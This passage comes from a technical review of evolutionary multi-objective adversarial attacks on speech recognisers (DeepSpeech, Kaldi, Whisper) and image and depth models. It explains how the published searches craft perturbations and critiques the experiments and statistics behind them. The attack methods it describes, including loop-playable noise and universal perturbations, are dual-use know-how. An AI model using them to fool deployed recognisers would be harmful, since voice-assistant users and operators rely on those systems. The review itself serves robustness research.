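Khare and colleagues give a candidate a high crowding distance if many others are close to it, whereas Deb and colleagues give it a low one. This is probably not a single misprint, because Khare and colleagues also write that mutation reduces crowding distance by scattering the population. If they also reversed the preference and kept candidates with low values, the survivors would be the same. They probably intended this, since they say the step serves to maintain diversity. But a program that combined the standard formula with a preference for low values would favor crowded candidates. In the table, it would keep P2 and throw out either P1, the quietest noise, or Q3, the most damaging. Their description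 is not enough to tell which version they ran.

Their loop departs from standard NSGA-II in other respects. They create 100 candidates for each recording but carry only 30 into the next generation. They also describe copying the k best candidates unchanged before sorting the rest, which the original algorithm does not need because the parents are already in the pool. From each pair of parents p₁ and p₂ they make three children:

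(p₁ + p₂)/2, (2p₁ + p₂)/3 and (p₁ + 2p₂)/3.

Both parents contain the same speech, so averaging them leaves the speech unchanged and mixes only the noise. If the two noises are unrelated and equally strong, they partly cancel, and their average has half the energy of either one. Crossover thus makes perturbations smaller whether or not the attack succeeds. New variation must come from mutation, which adds Gaussian noise to each audio sample with a probability of 0.005. In a two-second clip, that changes about 160 of the 32,000 samples. A single sample that differs sharply from its neighbours sounds like a click, so mutation is another possible source of the ticks that some listeners heard.

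The search ends after 50 generations, or earlier if the set of non-dominated candidates stays the same over two successive generations. Khare and colleagues take an unchanged set as a sign of convergence, but it may only mean that, by chance, no child in one batch was good enough to join the set.

### How MOEA/D divides the problem

*MOEA/D* (Zhang and Li, 2007) takes a different approach, called decomposition, which replaces a problem with several objectives with many single-objective subproblems. Each subproblem has a weight vector, a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. With two objectives, the vectors run in even steps from (1, 0), where only the error counts, to (0, 1), where only the size counts. The population holds one candidate per subproblem, the best found so far for its weights.

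A weighted sum would be the obvious way to turn the weights into a score. The attack papers use the Tchebycheff formula (also spelt Chebyshev) instead:

g(x | λ, z\*) = maxᵢ { λᵢ · |fᵢ(x) − zᵢ\*| }

Here x is the candidate, λ is the weight vector, and z\* is the reference point, which combines the best value of each objective. Generally, no single candidate achieves all these values. The true best values are unknown, so the algorithm uses the best it has found so far. For each objective, the formula multiplies the candidate's distance from the reference point by the objective's weight. The largest product is the candidate's score, and lower is better.

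A weighted sum can miss a good compromise whatever the weights, as it did with candidate D earlier. Three new candidates show how the Tchebycheff formula avoids this. The first number is the confidence in the correct class, and the second is the size of the perturbation, scaled so that the largest is 1. A = (0, 1) fools the classifier completely with the largest perturbation, B = (1, 0) is the unperturbed input, and C = (0.6, 0.6) lies between them. None of the three dominates another. The reference point is (0, 0).

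| Candidate | Confidence | Size | Weighted sum, equal weights | Tchebycheff, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the weight on confidence is λ, the weighted sum gives A a score of 1 − λ, B a score of λ, and C a score of 0.6. A or B always scores 0.5 or less, so no choice of λ makes C the best. With the Tchebycheff formula, C is the best for every λ between 0.375 and 0.625.

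A weighted sum never selects C because all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The minimum is where such a line, moving towards the origin, last touches the front. C lies beyond the line from A to B, where the front bulges away from the origin, so the moving line always passes C before it has passed both A and B. Points with the same Tchebycheff score form a corner instead, which can reach into the bulge. Zhang and Li state that, in general, some Pareto-optimal points on fronts of this shape cannot be reached by any weighted sum, but every Pareto-optimal point is a Tchebycheff optimum for some weight vector. The Tchebycheff formula has a kink wherever the largest product changes from one objective to another. This would be a problem for a method that needs derivatives, but an evolutionary algorithm only compares scores.

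With a confidence of 0.6, C has probably not fooled the classifier yet, but it is worth keeping as a parent because it has lowered the confidence with a smaller perturbation than A's.

The maximum depends only on the worst weighted objective, so two candidates can tie even when one dominates the other, as Zhang and Li mention. With both weights at 0.5, for example, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6) both score 0.3, although the first dominates the second. The replacement rule in the attack papers allows a child to replace a candidate with an equal score, so a worse candidate can displace a better one. Exact ties are rare when both objectives vary continuously, but more likely when an objective is a whole number, such as the count of changed pixels that Suzuki and colleagues use.

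The scale of the objectives also affects the score. In the example both run from 0 to 1, but an image perturbation measured in brightness levels might have a size of 5. Suppose one candidate has a confidence of 0.9 and a size of 5, and another has a confidence of 0.1 and a size of 6. With equal weights and a reference point of (0, 0), they score 2.5 and 3, so the failed attack is preferred because its score is lower. The successful attack is preferred only when the weight on confidence exceeds about 0.87, which is true in roughly an eighth of the subproblems. Zhang and Li recommend rescaling objectives that differ this much. Suzuki, Daimo, Ishida and their co-authors all write the formula without rescaling. If their programs follow that formula, their evenly spaced weights do not produce an even spread of trade-offs.

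### One generation of MOEA/D

Before the first generation, the algorithm finds each subproblem's neighbours, which are the subproblems with the most similar weights. Suzuki et al. and Daimo et al. both use ten neighbours. With 100 evenly spaced weight vectors, the neighbours of the subproblem with equal weights have error weights between about 0.45 and 0.55. Zhang and Li reasoned that subproblems with similar weights should have similar solutions, so a good perturbation for one should help the algorithm find good perturbations for its neighbours.

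In the version by Suzuki and colleagues, the algorithm works on a fifth of the subproblems in each generation, or 100 for a population of 500. These include the subproblems that hold the best candidate for each objective, and a tournament selects the rest. The algorithm then takes these steps for each chosen subproblem.

1. It decides where to look for partners. With a probability of 0.8 it uses only the neighbours, and otherwise the whole population.
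2. It creates a child by crossover. From the chosen range it draws two other candidates, r and s. For each variable k, with a probability CR, it computes yₖ = xₖ + F · (rₖ − sₖ), where x is the current candidate and F a fixed factor. Otherwise it copies xₖ.
3. It mutates some of the child's variables.
4. It builds the perturbation, submits the altered input to the model and computes the objectives. Ishida and Ono submit each child at all nine lags.
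5. It moves the reference point if the child has set a new best value on any objective.
6. It goes through the chosen range in random order and compares the child with each candidate it meets, using that candidate's weights. The child takes the first place where it scores at least as well, and the step ends.

The crossover formula comes from differential evolution, which the one-pixel attack also uses. Suppose the current candidate changes a pixel by 12 levels, r changes it by 30 and s changes it by 22. With F = 0.5, the child changes it by 12 + 0.5 × (30 − 22) = 16 levels. The step depends on how much the candidates differ, so as they become more alike, the search moves from large changes to fine adjustments without a preset schedule. Zhang and Li's original MOEA/D used other crossover operators. Li and Zhang (2009) added differential evolution in *Multiobjective Optimization Problems with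 Complicated Pareto Sets, MOEA/D and NSGA-II*.

This arithmetic suits brightness values better than the maps that assign a perturbation pattern to each block of an image, because the pattern numbers are only labels. If three candidates use patterns 3, 7 and 2 in a block, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 5.5. The program has to convert this to a whole number, and pattern 5 or 6 need not resemble any of the three. Crossover on the maps therefore behaves much like random mutation, except where the candidates already agree.

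The mutation is polynomial mutation, which mostly makes small changes and occasionally a large one. It adds δ · Δ to a variable, where Δ is the largest permitted change. With u drawn at random between 0 and 1,

δ = (2u)^(1/(n+1)) − 1 if u < 0.5
δ = 1 − (2(1 − u))^(1/(n+1)) otherwise.

The number n controls how strongly the changes cluster around zero. Zhang and Li set it to 20 in their tests, which makes half of all changes smaller than 3.3 per cent of the maximum and one in fifty larger than 17 per cent. If the maximum is 200 brightness levels, half are below about 7 levels and one in fifty exceeds 34.

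The limit of one replacement in the last step helps keep the population varied. In the original MOEA/D, a child could replace the candidates of all its neighbours, so one good perturbation could quickly fill a stretch of the population with copies of itself. Zhang and Li warn that if the neighbourhood is too small, the parents are nearly identical and the search stops exploring, and if it is too large, the parents suit other subproblems and produce poor children. Drawing from the whole population one time in five gives a search with small neighbourhoods some of the benefits of large ones.

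### Where the search starts

Ishida and Ono, like Daimo and colleagues, start from candidates drawn uniformly from the whole search space. In high dimensions, such candidates vary little in size. If each of 16,000 audio samples receives an independent random change from the same range, loud and quiet changes average out, and the overall loudness of any two noises typically differs by less than 1 per cent. The initial candidates are therefore all loud and cover hardly any of the trade-off between error and size. Ishida and Ono report that their early candidates were large and still did not fool the model. In the run they plot, confidence in the correct word began to fall below 0.5 only after 250 of 2,000 generations.

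Khare and colleagues also start from uniform noise, which they add to the original recording. They expect this to converge faster than a purely random start but do not report testing this.

In one method, Suzuki and colleagues include the unperturbed image among the candidates, so that crossover can combine it with others to produce fainter perturbations. They report that this made the trade-off between confidence and perturbation size clearer on five ImageNet pictures.

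For the search that trades the number of changed pixels against the total change, they instead divided the initial population into eight groups with different limits. One group could change at most 0.5 per cent of the pixels, but by up to 200 levels. At the other extreme, a group could change 95 per cent of them by up to 16 levels. The paper does not comment on it, but in six of the eight groups, the permitted share of pixels multiplied by the permitted change is between 15 and 20 levels per pixel. These six groups therefore start with a similar ceiling on the total change, spread over anything from a fifth of the pixels to nearly all of them. Without these limits, a random start would change almost every pixel, and the search would have to set thousands of variables back to exactly zero to reach the sparse end of the front.

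### Steering towards successful attacks

A plain multi-objective search spends part of its effort on perturbations that are small because they achieve nothing. A constraint, such as a confidence in the correct class below 0.4, can prevent this. Deb and colleagues extended NSGA-II to handle constraints by changing the definition of dominance:

- A candidate that meets the constraints beats one that does not.
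- If neither meets them, the one with the smaller total violation wins.
- If both meet them, ordinary dominance decides.

Suzuki and colleagues use the same three rules in the last step of MOEA/D, with the Tchebycheff score in place of dominance. With the threshold of 0.4, a candidate with a confidence of 0.6 violates the constraint by 0.2 and one with 0.9 violates it by 0.5, so the first wins even if its perturbation is ten times as large. The search therefore begins by lowering confidence, however large the perturbation, and considers perturbation size only among candidates below the threshold. This also removes most of the scaling problem, since a failed attack can no longer win by having a slightly smaller perturbation.

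In exchange, the search loses the part of the front above the threshold. The constraint also conflicts with seeding the unperturbed image, which would otherwise stay at the edge of the front. The classifier recognises most of the original pictures with a confidence above 0.95, far over the threshold, so under the rules any successful child compared with the unperturbed image replaces it. The seeded runs are described as having the same conditions as an earlier experiment with the threshold, so it is unclear how the seed and the constraint worked together.

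For a constraint to guide the search, candidates must also be able to violate it to different degrees. A constraint on confidence allows this, but a rule that the transcript must change does not, because all candidates that leave the text intact violate it equally.

### Choosing one example from the front

The search returns a set of candidates, but a demonstration usually needs only one. Suzuki and colleagues leave the choice to a person, and they picked one perturbation from the front of their rotation experiment without giving a selection rule. Ishida and Ono selected one noise per word from the corner of the front where both the mean and the standard deviation of confidence are low. This favours noises that work at every lag but ignores the third objective, MFCC distance, so the chosen noises may not be the quietest that would have worked.

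Khare and colleagues automate the choice by taking the "most dominant" candidate of the last generation, breaking ties at random. The effect of this rule depends on how they measure dominance. If they rank candidates by front, every member of the first front ties for first place. In the earlier table, P1, Q1, Q2 and Q3 would then be equally likely to be chosen, so a quarter of the time the result would be P1, which causes no error. If they instead count how many others each candidate dominates, ties are less common and candidates in the middle of the front have an advantage.

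Under either reading, the chosen example may not have the most errors of those on the front. The average word error rates in the paper therefore describe only the candidates this rule selected, and the same searches may have found more damaging noises. Results would be easier to compare across studies if researchers used a rule such as "the smallest perturbation that changes the label" and fixed it before the run.

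### What the search does not guarantee

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the true Pareto front. Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II on artificial problems with known fronts. One of them has only ten variables but about 794 billion local fronts, sets of candidates that no small change can improve, and just one of these is the true front. With a population of 100 and 25,000 evaluations, NSGA-II got stuck on local fronts. It reached the true front after they changed the mutation setting to allow larger jumps. They could tell that the first setting had failed only because they already knew the true front.

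The searches on images, sound and depth maps described here have between several hundred and 32,000 variables and use populations of 30 to 500. Even with many variables, a neural network may have so many weak spots that finding one is easy. Suzuki and colleagues consider it possible that the search space contains many nearly optimal perturbations. That would help an attacker who needs any successful example, but not an evaluator who wants to know the smallest successful perturbation.

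Deb and colleagues cite a proof by Rudolph that a simple algorithm in which parents compete with their children converges to the Pareto front. Long-run convergence does not establish how close a search will be to the front after 50 generations, or after the 5,000 that Daimo and colleagues allow.

The front is also incomplete by design. Zhang and Li consider it very time-consuming, if not impossible, to obtain a complete front for most problems, so they aim for a manageable number of evenly spread points. A final population of 100 holds at most 100 such points. If a perturbation of size 3 fails and the next point on the front, at size 5, succeeds, the search may have missed a successful attack of size 4, or none may exist. A successful point therefore gives an upper limit on the perturbation size needed to fool the model on that input, and anyone with access to the same model can check it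 by resubmitting the altered input.

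## Experiments on speech recognition

Khare and colleagues tested their attack on two speech recognisers, using 100 clips from Common Voice. One was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a single neural network that turns sound directly into text. The other was a Kaldi model of an older type, in which a network recognises speech sounds and separate components assemble them into words. The researchers attacked both recognisers with and without a target text, using two search algorithms. Each search had a population of 100 and ran for at most 50 generations.

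One algorithm was NSGA-II. The other, a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm (MOGA), also ranks candidates by dominance but ignores crowding. It chooses parents in three ways, two of which start from separate rankings for text error and similarity of sound. Same-rank selection pairs candidates at the same position in the two rankings. Inverse-rank selection reverses one ranking before pairing. Roulette-wheel selection draws parents with probability proportional to fitness. Khare and colleagues say that inverse ranking maintains diversity, but it could reduce it. The most damaging noise is often also the loudest, so inverse ranking tends to pair it with itself or with a similar noise.

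The table gives their results. In the untargeted rows, more word errors mean a stronger attack. In the targeted rows, the numbers are distances in words from the target text, so lower is better for the attacker. The correlation is between the original and altered audio.

| Attack | Recogniser | Before the attack | After, MOGA | After, NSGA-II | Correlation, MOGA | Correlation, NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
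| Untargeted | Kaldi | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.68 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Untargeted | DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Targeted | Kaldi | about 5 to 6 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Targeted | DeepSpeech | about 5 to 6 | 2.14 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Neither algorithm is consistently better. NSGA-II caused more errors on Kaldi, and MOGA caused more on DeepSpeech. In the targeted attacks, they tied on one recogniser and NSGA-II did better on the other. Khare and colleagues report only averages, without the spread between clips or repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

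### What the 980 per cent means

Khare and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack raises word error rates by up to 980 per cent. The 980 per cent is DeepSpeech's rise from 0.5 to 5.4, since (5.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 9.8. Kaldi's rise from 1.0 to 4.68 gives the 368 per cent they report in the text. Both percentages use whichever algorithm did better on that recogniser; the other algorithm would give 640 per cent for DeepSpeech and 290 per cent for Kaldi. The two headline figures also differ largely because of the starting values. DeepSpeech made 4.9 more errors and Kaldi 3.68 more, but DeepSpeech started from half as many.

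Khare and colleagues call these values word error rates without giving a formula, but they look like average numbers of wrong words per clip. A conventional rate of 5.4 would mean more than five errors for every word spoken. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed one per word, so the rest would have to be insertions, and a five-word sentence would come back with at least 22 extra words. In the three untargeted examples that Khare and colleagues print, however, the altered transcripts are no longer than the originals and contain four, two and five errors. Khare and colleagues also describe the targeted results as a number of words away from the target.

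They put the typical sentence length at about five words. On that basis, the conventional word error rate rose from roughly 10 to just over 100 per cent for DeepSpeech, and from 20 to about 94 per cent for Kaldi. The attack therefore left almost no words intact on average, which is a strong result even without the percentage in the abstract.

Khare and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same strength, so it is less clear how many of the recognisers' errors came from the search and how many any noise that strong would have caused.

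### How close the targeted attacks came

For a clip of n words, Khare and colleagues drew a random phrase of two to n + 1 words from the data as the target. A target that shares no words with the original is n words away, or n + 1 if the target is longer. This explains the starting distance of five to six words.

In the text, Khare and colleagues report that the DeepSpeech transcripts ended up 1.0 words from their targets on average and the Kaldi transcripts 1.83, but the best values in their table are 1.5 and 3.33. They do not explain the difference, which may come from two versions of the experiment. The table is the safer source because it separates the two algorithms, but readers cannot confirm either set of figures from the paper.

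The choice matters most for Kaldi. If all target lengths were equally likely and the clips had five words, the average target had four. An empty transcript would then be four words away from the target on average. Kaldi's 3.33 is only slightly better, so most of its apparent progress from five or six words could come from losing the original words rather than producing the target ones. With a distance of 1.83, or with DeepSpeech's 1.5, the attack clearly steered the transcript towards the target.

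An average distance also doesn't show how many clips matched their target exactly, which matters if the attacker wants a voice assistant to carry out a command. Of the three targeted examples in the paper, one matches exactly ("a cat"), one adds the word "shapes" to "all of these", and one returns "I love" instead of "that I love you".

Khare and colleagues ran the earlier attack by Taori and colleagues on the same clips and targets and measured an average distance of 5.0. The distance was about the same before the attack, so the earlier attack achieved almost nothing in this test. Khare and colleagues do not say how long they ran it or how they chose its settings.

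### What 27 listeners can establish

Khare and colleagues gave their 27 listeners 24 altered clips each, drawn at random from the targeted and untargeted attacks. The listeners wrote down what they heard and rated the effort on a scale from 1 to 4. More than 80 per cent needed little or no effort. A full set of responses would have contained 648 transcriptions, but the analysis uses only 225 data points, and the paper does not account for the rest.

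The listeners' transcripts had an average "word error rate" of 1.5, which is again probably a number of wrong words. Khare and colleagues conclude that people found no significant difference between the altered clips and the originals. The figure cannot support this conclusion, because they give no error rate for people transcribing the originals. People did understand the altered speech considerably better than the recognisers, which made between 3.7 and 5.4 errors on the clips from the untargeted attacks.

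The number of answers also limits what follows from the listeners' 50 per cent success rate in telling originals from altered clips. If all 225 data points were independent answers to this question, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points either way. But several answers from one person are not independent, and in the extreme case, where each person counts as a single answer, the margin grows to about 19 points. The test can therefore rule out an alteration that nearly everyone notices, but it can't distinguish guessing from a modest ability to hear the difference.

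The 73 per cent for natural-sounding clips and the 27 per cent for ticks are probably shares of answers, since no whole number of people out of 27 comes to 73 per cent. These figures also do not fit well with the 50 per cent result. If listeners heard ticks only in altered clips, recognised 27 per cent of those clips by them and guessed on all other clips, they would be right about 57 per cent of the time, assuming equal numbers of original and altered clips. The difference may be within the margin of error, or the volunteers' original recordings may also have contained ticks.

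The test pools the clips from both recognisers and both kinds of attack, so it is unclear whether the clips that caused the most errors were also the ones that sounded altered.

### Noise that works at any moment

Ishida and Ono attacked a much simpler model, a classifier that sorts one-second recordings into ten command words such as "on", "off" and "stop". It classifies about 90 per cent of the recordings correctly and gives a confidence for each word, unlike a recogniser that returns only text. Ishida and Ono call a noise "adjust-free" if it fools the model at every lag of up to half a second in either direction.

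The attack produced such a noise for six of the ten words. The other four did not meet the criterion, although only "left" is described as a failure. Its noise did not fool the classifier at some lags, for instance between −0.25 and −0.15 seconds and between 0.25 and 0.35 seconds. For the remaining three words, the noise lowered confidence over the whole range, but presumably not far enough everywhere.

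The criterion for success is approximate. Ishida and Ono count a noise as successful if it keeps the confidence in the correct word below 0.49, which was the average of the highest confidence in any wrong word. But a correct word with a confidence of 0.45 can still rank first if the remaining 0.55 is spread over several others. Counting the lags at which the label changed would have been more direct.

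If the search's nine lags were evenly spaced, they were 0.125 seconds apart, and both ranges in which the noise for "left" failed would fit between two neighbouring lags. The search could then have missed the failures because it never tested there. However, Ishida and Ono describe the lags as random, so this is only a possible explanation. More lags would make such gaps less likely but require more queries per candidate.

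The results appear to rest on one recording per word. Even if the ten recordings were a random sample, six successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The successes show that such noises exist for this classifier, but give little indication of how often a search would find one.

According to Ishida and Ono, an attacker could play an adjust-free noise in a loop and would not need to time it. With a one-second noise, starting 0.7 seconds late is the same as starting the next repetition 0.3 seconds early, so lags of up to half a second in either direction cover every case. This argument assumes that the simulation also loops the noise. If the simulation filled the gap with silence, the model would have received only part of the noise at large lags, and a real loop would add sound that the search never tested. Ishida and Ono do not specify which method they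 used.

### What the comparison isolates

Ishida and Ono compared their noises with those from the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. At a lag near zero, both attacks made confidence in the correct word low. With even a small lag, confidence quickly recovered under the older attack, whereas the new noises kept it low over most or all of the range of lags.

The comparison shows that an attack must account for lags during the search to be robust to them. It does not show that this requires a multi-objective algorithm, because Alzantot and colleagues did not design their algorithm to handle lags. A fairer test would use a genetic algorithm whose single objective is the average confidence over the same nine lags. Alzantot and colleagues also capped the loudness of their noise, while Ishida and Ono set no limit on MFCC distance when choosing theirs. Because Ishida and Ono neither compare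 the loudness of the two sets of noises nor report a listening test, part of the robustness may come from louder noise.

The same problem affects the pair of noises for the word "down", which Ishida and Ono use as evidence for including the standard deviation as an objective. Both noises come from the same set of non-dominated candidates. The noise that worked at every lag equals the other on the mean and beats it on the standard deviation, so it must be worse on the third objective, MFCC distance, or it would dominate the other. The pair therefore shows what an attacker can gain by accepting a larger perturbation, but the benefit of the deviation objective alone remains unmeasured. Measuring it would require a second search without that objective and a comparison at equal MFCC distance.

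The experiments simulated all lags in software and did not play the noises through a loudspeaker. Playing them in a room would add echoes and background sound, and the loudspeaker and microphone would also change the signal. Ono's group has since moved towards such conditions. In *Physics‐in‐the‐Loop Evolutionary Adversarial Attack to Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Akagaki, Tajima and Ono (2026) propose an attack meant to uncover threats in practical environments when the recogniser returns only its final output. Their abstract does not describe the attack as multi-objective.

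### Recognisers of the Whisper generation

DeepSpeech, Kaldi and the command classifier are older targets. OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used family of speech recognisers, on 680,000 hours of varied and often noisy recordings, so results on older models may not apply to it. At least one multi-objective evolutionary attack on a Whisper model was published in July 2026, and there are a few related attacks that differ from it in some way.

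Papers use "multi-objective" in different senses. *MORE* (2026) uses it for an attack that makes speech recognisers return transcripts that are both wrong and very long, and so take more computation to produce. Both goals are kinds of damage, whereas Khare and colleagues weigh damage against how much the attack changes the sound.

In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) use the same two goals as Khare and colleagues but merge them into one score. The score is the transcription error, counted in characters, minus ten times a penalty for noise above a chosen energy limit. A genetic algorithm uses this score to evolve a single four-second noise meant to disrupt any recording. The targets are Whisper's base model and Wav2Vec 2.0.

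Wav2Vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 7.1 per cent on clean recordings. The rate rose to 11.6 per cent when the noise was limited to 20 per cent of the speech's average energy, to 50.5 per cent when the limit was 50 per cent, and to 66.7 per cent when it was 100 per cent. A Pareto front describes this trade-off between noise and error, but Reif and colleagues had to repeat the search for each limit. They suggest a multi-objective search as future work and cite Khare and colleagues as the model.

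They also ran the kind of control that Khare and colleagues left out. Ten random noises, drawn in the same way as the starting population, left Wav2Vec 2.0's error rates close to those on clean speech, so the attack's errors did not come from adding just any noise. The control is imperfect because the evolved noises may have been louder than the random ones.

Whisper was much harder to attack. The score on Wav2Vec 2.0 rose steeply in the first generations, while on Whisper it climbed slowly and sometimes fell. Reif and colleagues give two reasons. Small changes in the noise often left the transcript unchanged, which gave the search little guidance. The same input also did not always produce the same transcript, so a noise that had succeeded once could fail when they tried it again. They conclude that query-only optimisation against such a robust model is "flawed by design".

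The second problem, that identical inputs can produce different transcripts, depends on the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, set Whisper's temperature to zero, so identical inputs produce identical transcripts, apart from differences caused by small irregularities in the graphics processor. A developer testing a model can set the temperature, but an outside attacker may not be able to.

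Their method, GATAS, is a multi-objective evolutionary search that uses only Whisper's final transcripts. It ranks candidates by dominance and crowding distance, like NSGA-II, and keeps an archive of all non-dominated candidates it has found. It differs from the earlier speech attacks mainly in its encoding, which represents changes to how a speech synthesiser pronounces a sentence rather than noise added to a recording.

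The synthesiser, StyleTTS2, represents each phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as the first sound of "light") by 512 numbers. GATAS draws a second, random set of numbers with similar statistics and mixes the two:

h′ = (1 − κ) · h + κ · r

Here h is the normal representation of a phoneme, r is the random one, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The search chooses only the weights, one per phoneme, so a sentence of 30 phonemes has 30 search variables, compared with 32,000 for two seconds of sound in the attack by Khare and colleagues. The synthesiser turns the mixture into speech, which keeps most candidates from sounding like noise.

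One objective is the share of the original content words that remain in the transcript. Words such as "the" and "on" do not count, and neither do changes between "banana" and "bananas". The other objective is PESQ, a standard formula that estimates how much worse a sound is than a reference, with raw scores from −0.5 to 4.5. A search stops early if at least half of the content words are missing and the PESQ score is about 3.5 or better. Otherwise it runs for 100 generations with a population of 100.

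Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, using 100 short English sentences spoken in one synthetic voice. GATAS changed the transcript for 98 per cent of them. In one example, "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" became "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road".

The 98 per cent success rate counts any change to the transcript, a weaker condition than the one for stopping early. Many of the changes seem to have been small, since on average less than 5 per cent of the characters differed, or about two in a 42-character sentence. To meet the stricter condition, a sentence with five content words would have to lose three of them, which takes at least three changed characters. Many of the successful cases therefore probably did not meet it.

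### The same search with another encoding

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also ran the search on the waveform, using the same algorithm and objectives but mixing the synthesised speech with random noise. This version changed the transcript for 99 per cent of the sentences but ruined the sound. Ten listeners rated the technical quality of ten clips from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.24 for the waveform version, 4.81 for GATAS and 4.92 for unaltered synthetic speech.

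The researchers attribute the gap to the encoding, since everything else was the same. They also argue that an attack on the waveform cannot change the meaning without degrading the signal. Their own results contradict the strong form of this claim. A gradient attack with full access to Whisper, which also alters the waveform, changed every transcript and received a quality rating of 3.73. Much less damaging waveform perturbations therefore exist, but the evolutionary search did not find them. One reason may be that the search draws its initial weights uniformly between 0 and 1. The first candidates are therefore half noise on average, and thousands of variables have to move close to zero before the speech sounds clean again. Suzuki and colleagues avoided this difficulty in images by starting some groups with few changed pixels.

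For GATAS, it is harder to tell whether Whisper made a mistake at all. The method deliberately changes the pronunciation, so if the synthesiser now produces "night" instead of "light", a transcript with "night" is correct. The PESQ score gives some protection against such changes, but one altered consonant may barely affect the score for a whole sentence. The listeners rated how clear the sound was and how coherent the sentence seemed, but they were not asked to write down the words. Coherence averaged 3.86 for GATAS clips and 4.01 for unaltered ones.

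Reif and colleagues asked 19 listeners to transcribe eight clips that Wav2Vec 2.0 had got badly wrong. The listeners could hear the noise but made far fewer errors than the model. The same test on GATAS clips would distinguish recognition errors from accurate transcripts of altered speech.

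## Experiments on image classification and depth estimation

Ono's group tested its image attacks on far fewer inputs than the 100 clips that Khare and colleagues used for speech. Suzuki and colleagues attacked two classifiers with seven pictures in total, and Daimo and colleagues attacked two depth models in 14 scenes. Both teams chose their own examples, and neither reports a success rate over a random sample of images. Their results show that adversarial perturbations exist for these models, but not how often a search would find one.

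### Few strong changes or many faint ones

The first classifier that Suzuki and colleagues attacked was a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They trained it with ten passes through 45,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and do not report its accuracy. They attacked it with one picture of a frog, which it classified correctly with 99.28 per cent confidence. They used the search that trades off the number of changed pixels against the total change and requires a confidence in "frog" below 20 per cent. It ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 500.

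The final front included examples with 15 to just over 400 changed pixels. Suzuki and colleagues print three of them, all of which the network classified as a deer, with confidences of 50.3, 45.9 and 41.8 per cent. In two of the three, the changes are distributed similarly over the picture, so these two may be variants of one solution.

The front covers part of the gap between the one-pixel attack and gradient attacks, but its lower end may reflect how Suzuki and colleagues set up the search. The sparsest group in the starting population could change at most 0.5 per cent of the picture, which is 5 of the 1,024 pixels or 15 of the 3,072 channel values. If they counted channel values, the sparsest example on the front has 15 changes, exactly the limit for that group. Crossover and mutation seldom set a value back to exactly zero, so the search could not easily find sparser examples.

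The upper end of the front is more informative about the network. Both objectives measure the size of the perturbation, so the front stops where changing more pixels no longer reduces the total change. One likely reason is that a given amount of change does the most damage at the pixels to which the network is most sensitive. Spreading it over other pixels weakens the attack, so the search has to compensate with a larger total change.

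### The frog at nine angles

For the rotation experiment, Suzuki and colleagues used the same network and the same frog image. They picked one perturbation from the final front and tested it at nine angles.

| Rotation | Confidence in "frog", original | Confidence in "frog", perturbed | Top label, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 26.8% | 1.0% | Cat, 65.1% |
| −45° | 20.9% | 1.2% | Cat, 69.3% |
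| −30° | 98.9% | 0.9% | Truck, 96.3% |
| −15° | 90.6% | 1.8% | Bird, 65.6% |
| 0° | 99.3% | 3.6% | Deer, 77.0% |
| 15° | 99.5% | 5.9% | Truck, 44.0% |
| 30° | 94.6% | 2.7% | Truck, 64.5% |
| 45° | 77.0% | 1.1% | Cat, 60.6% |
| 60° | 70.5% | 3.2% | Cat, 47.6% |

The average confidence in "frog" fell from 75.3 to 2.4 per cent. The network mislabelled the perturbed picture at every angle, but it also mislabelled the original at −60 and −45 degrees, so the perturbation turned a correct label into a wrong one at only seven angles. The wrong label varied with the angle because the objectives only lower the confidence in "frog", without favouring any other class.

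It is unclear how much of this robustness came from including rotations in the search. Suzuki and colleagues could have used the perturbations from the first experiment as a control, since these were made for the same frog without any rotation, but they do not report rotating them. They also do not say which angles the search used. If it used the nine in the table, the perturbation could still fail at angles in between, as Ishida and Ono's noise for "left" failed at some lags.

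### Larger photographs

The second classifier was VGG16, a widely used 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. Suzuki and colleagues first compared their encodings on one picture of a tabby cat. VGG16 gave the original a confidence of 60.8 per cent for "tabby" and 30.4 per cent for "tiger cat". All the encodings produced a misclassification:

| Encoding | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of 3 × 3 squares | Envelope | 13.6% |
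| One frequency pattern | Jigsaw puzzle | 76.4% |
| Five frequency patterns | Purse | 20.8% |
| Ten frequency patterns | Coyote | 35.2% |

The labels suggest how each perturbation changed the picture. A single pattern repeated across blocks creates a regular texture, which may be why the network labelled the picture a jigsaw puzzle. With ten patterns, the labels after "coyote" were "wallaby", "wombat", "hare" and "German shepherd". All are furry animals, so this perturbation apparently left more of the cat's appearance intact.

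Suzuki and colleagues then attacked five more photographs with frequency patterns. The classifier labelled an airliner as an aircraft carrier (94.9 per cent), a tiger cat as a leopard (31.3 per cent), an electric guitar as an eft, or young newt (19.7 per cent), a plastic bag as a sock (22.5 per cent), and a promontory as an alp (17.8 per cent).

In seven of the nine VGG16 examples, the top label had a confidence of about 35 per cent or less. An application that discards uncertain answers would probably have rejected these outputs. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the airliner picture resembles very few other classes because it has so little texture, so almost all of the lost confidence went to one of them.

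The errors also differ in seriousness. The related labels that Suzuki and colleagues accepted as correct for the tiger cat include "lynx" but not "leopard". Mistaking the tiger cat for a leopard therefore counts as a successful attack, just as mistaking a guitar for a newt does. If the list had included "leopard", that result would have counted as a failure.

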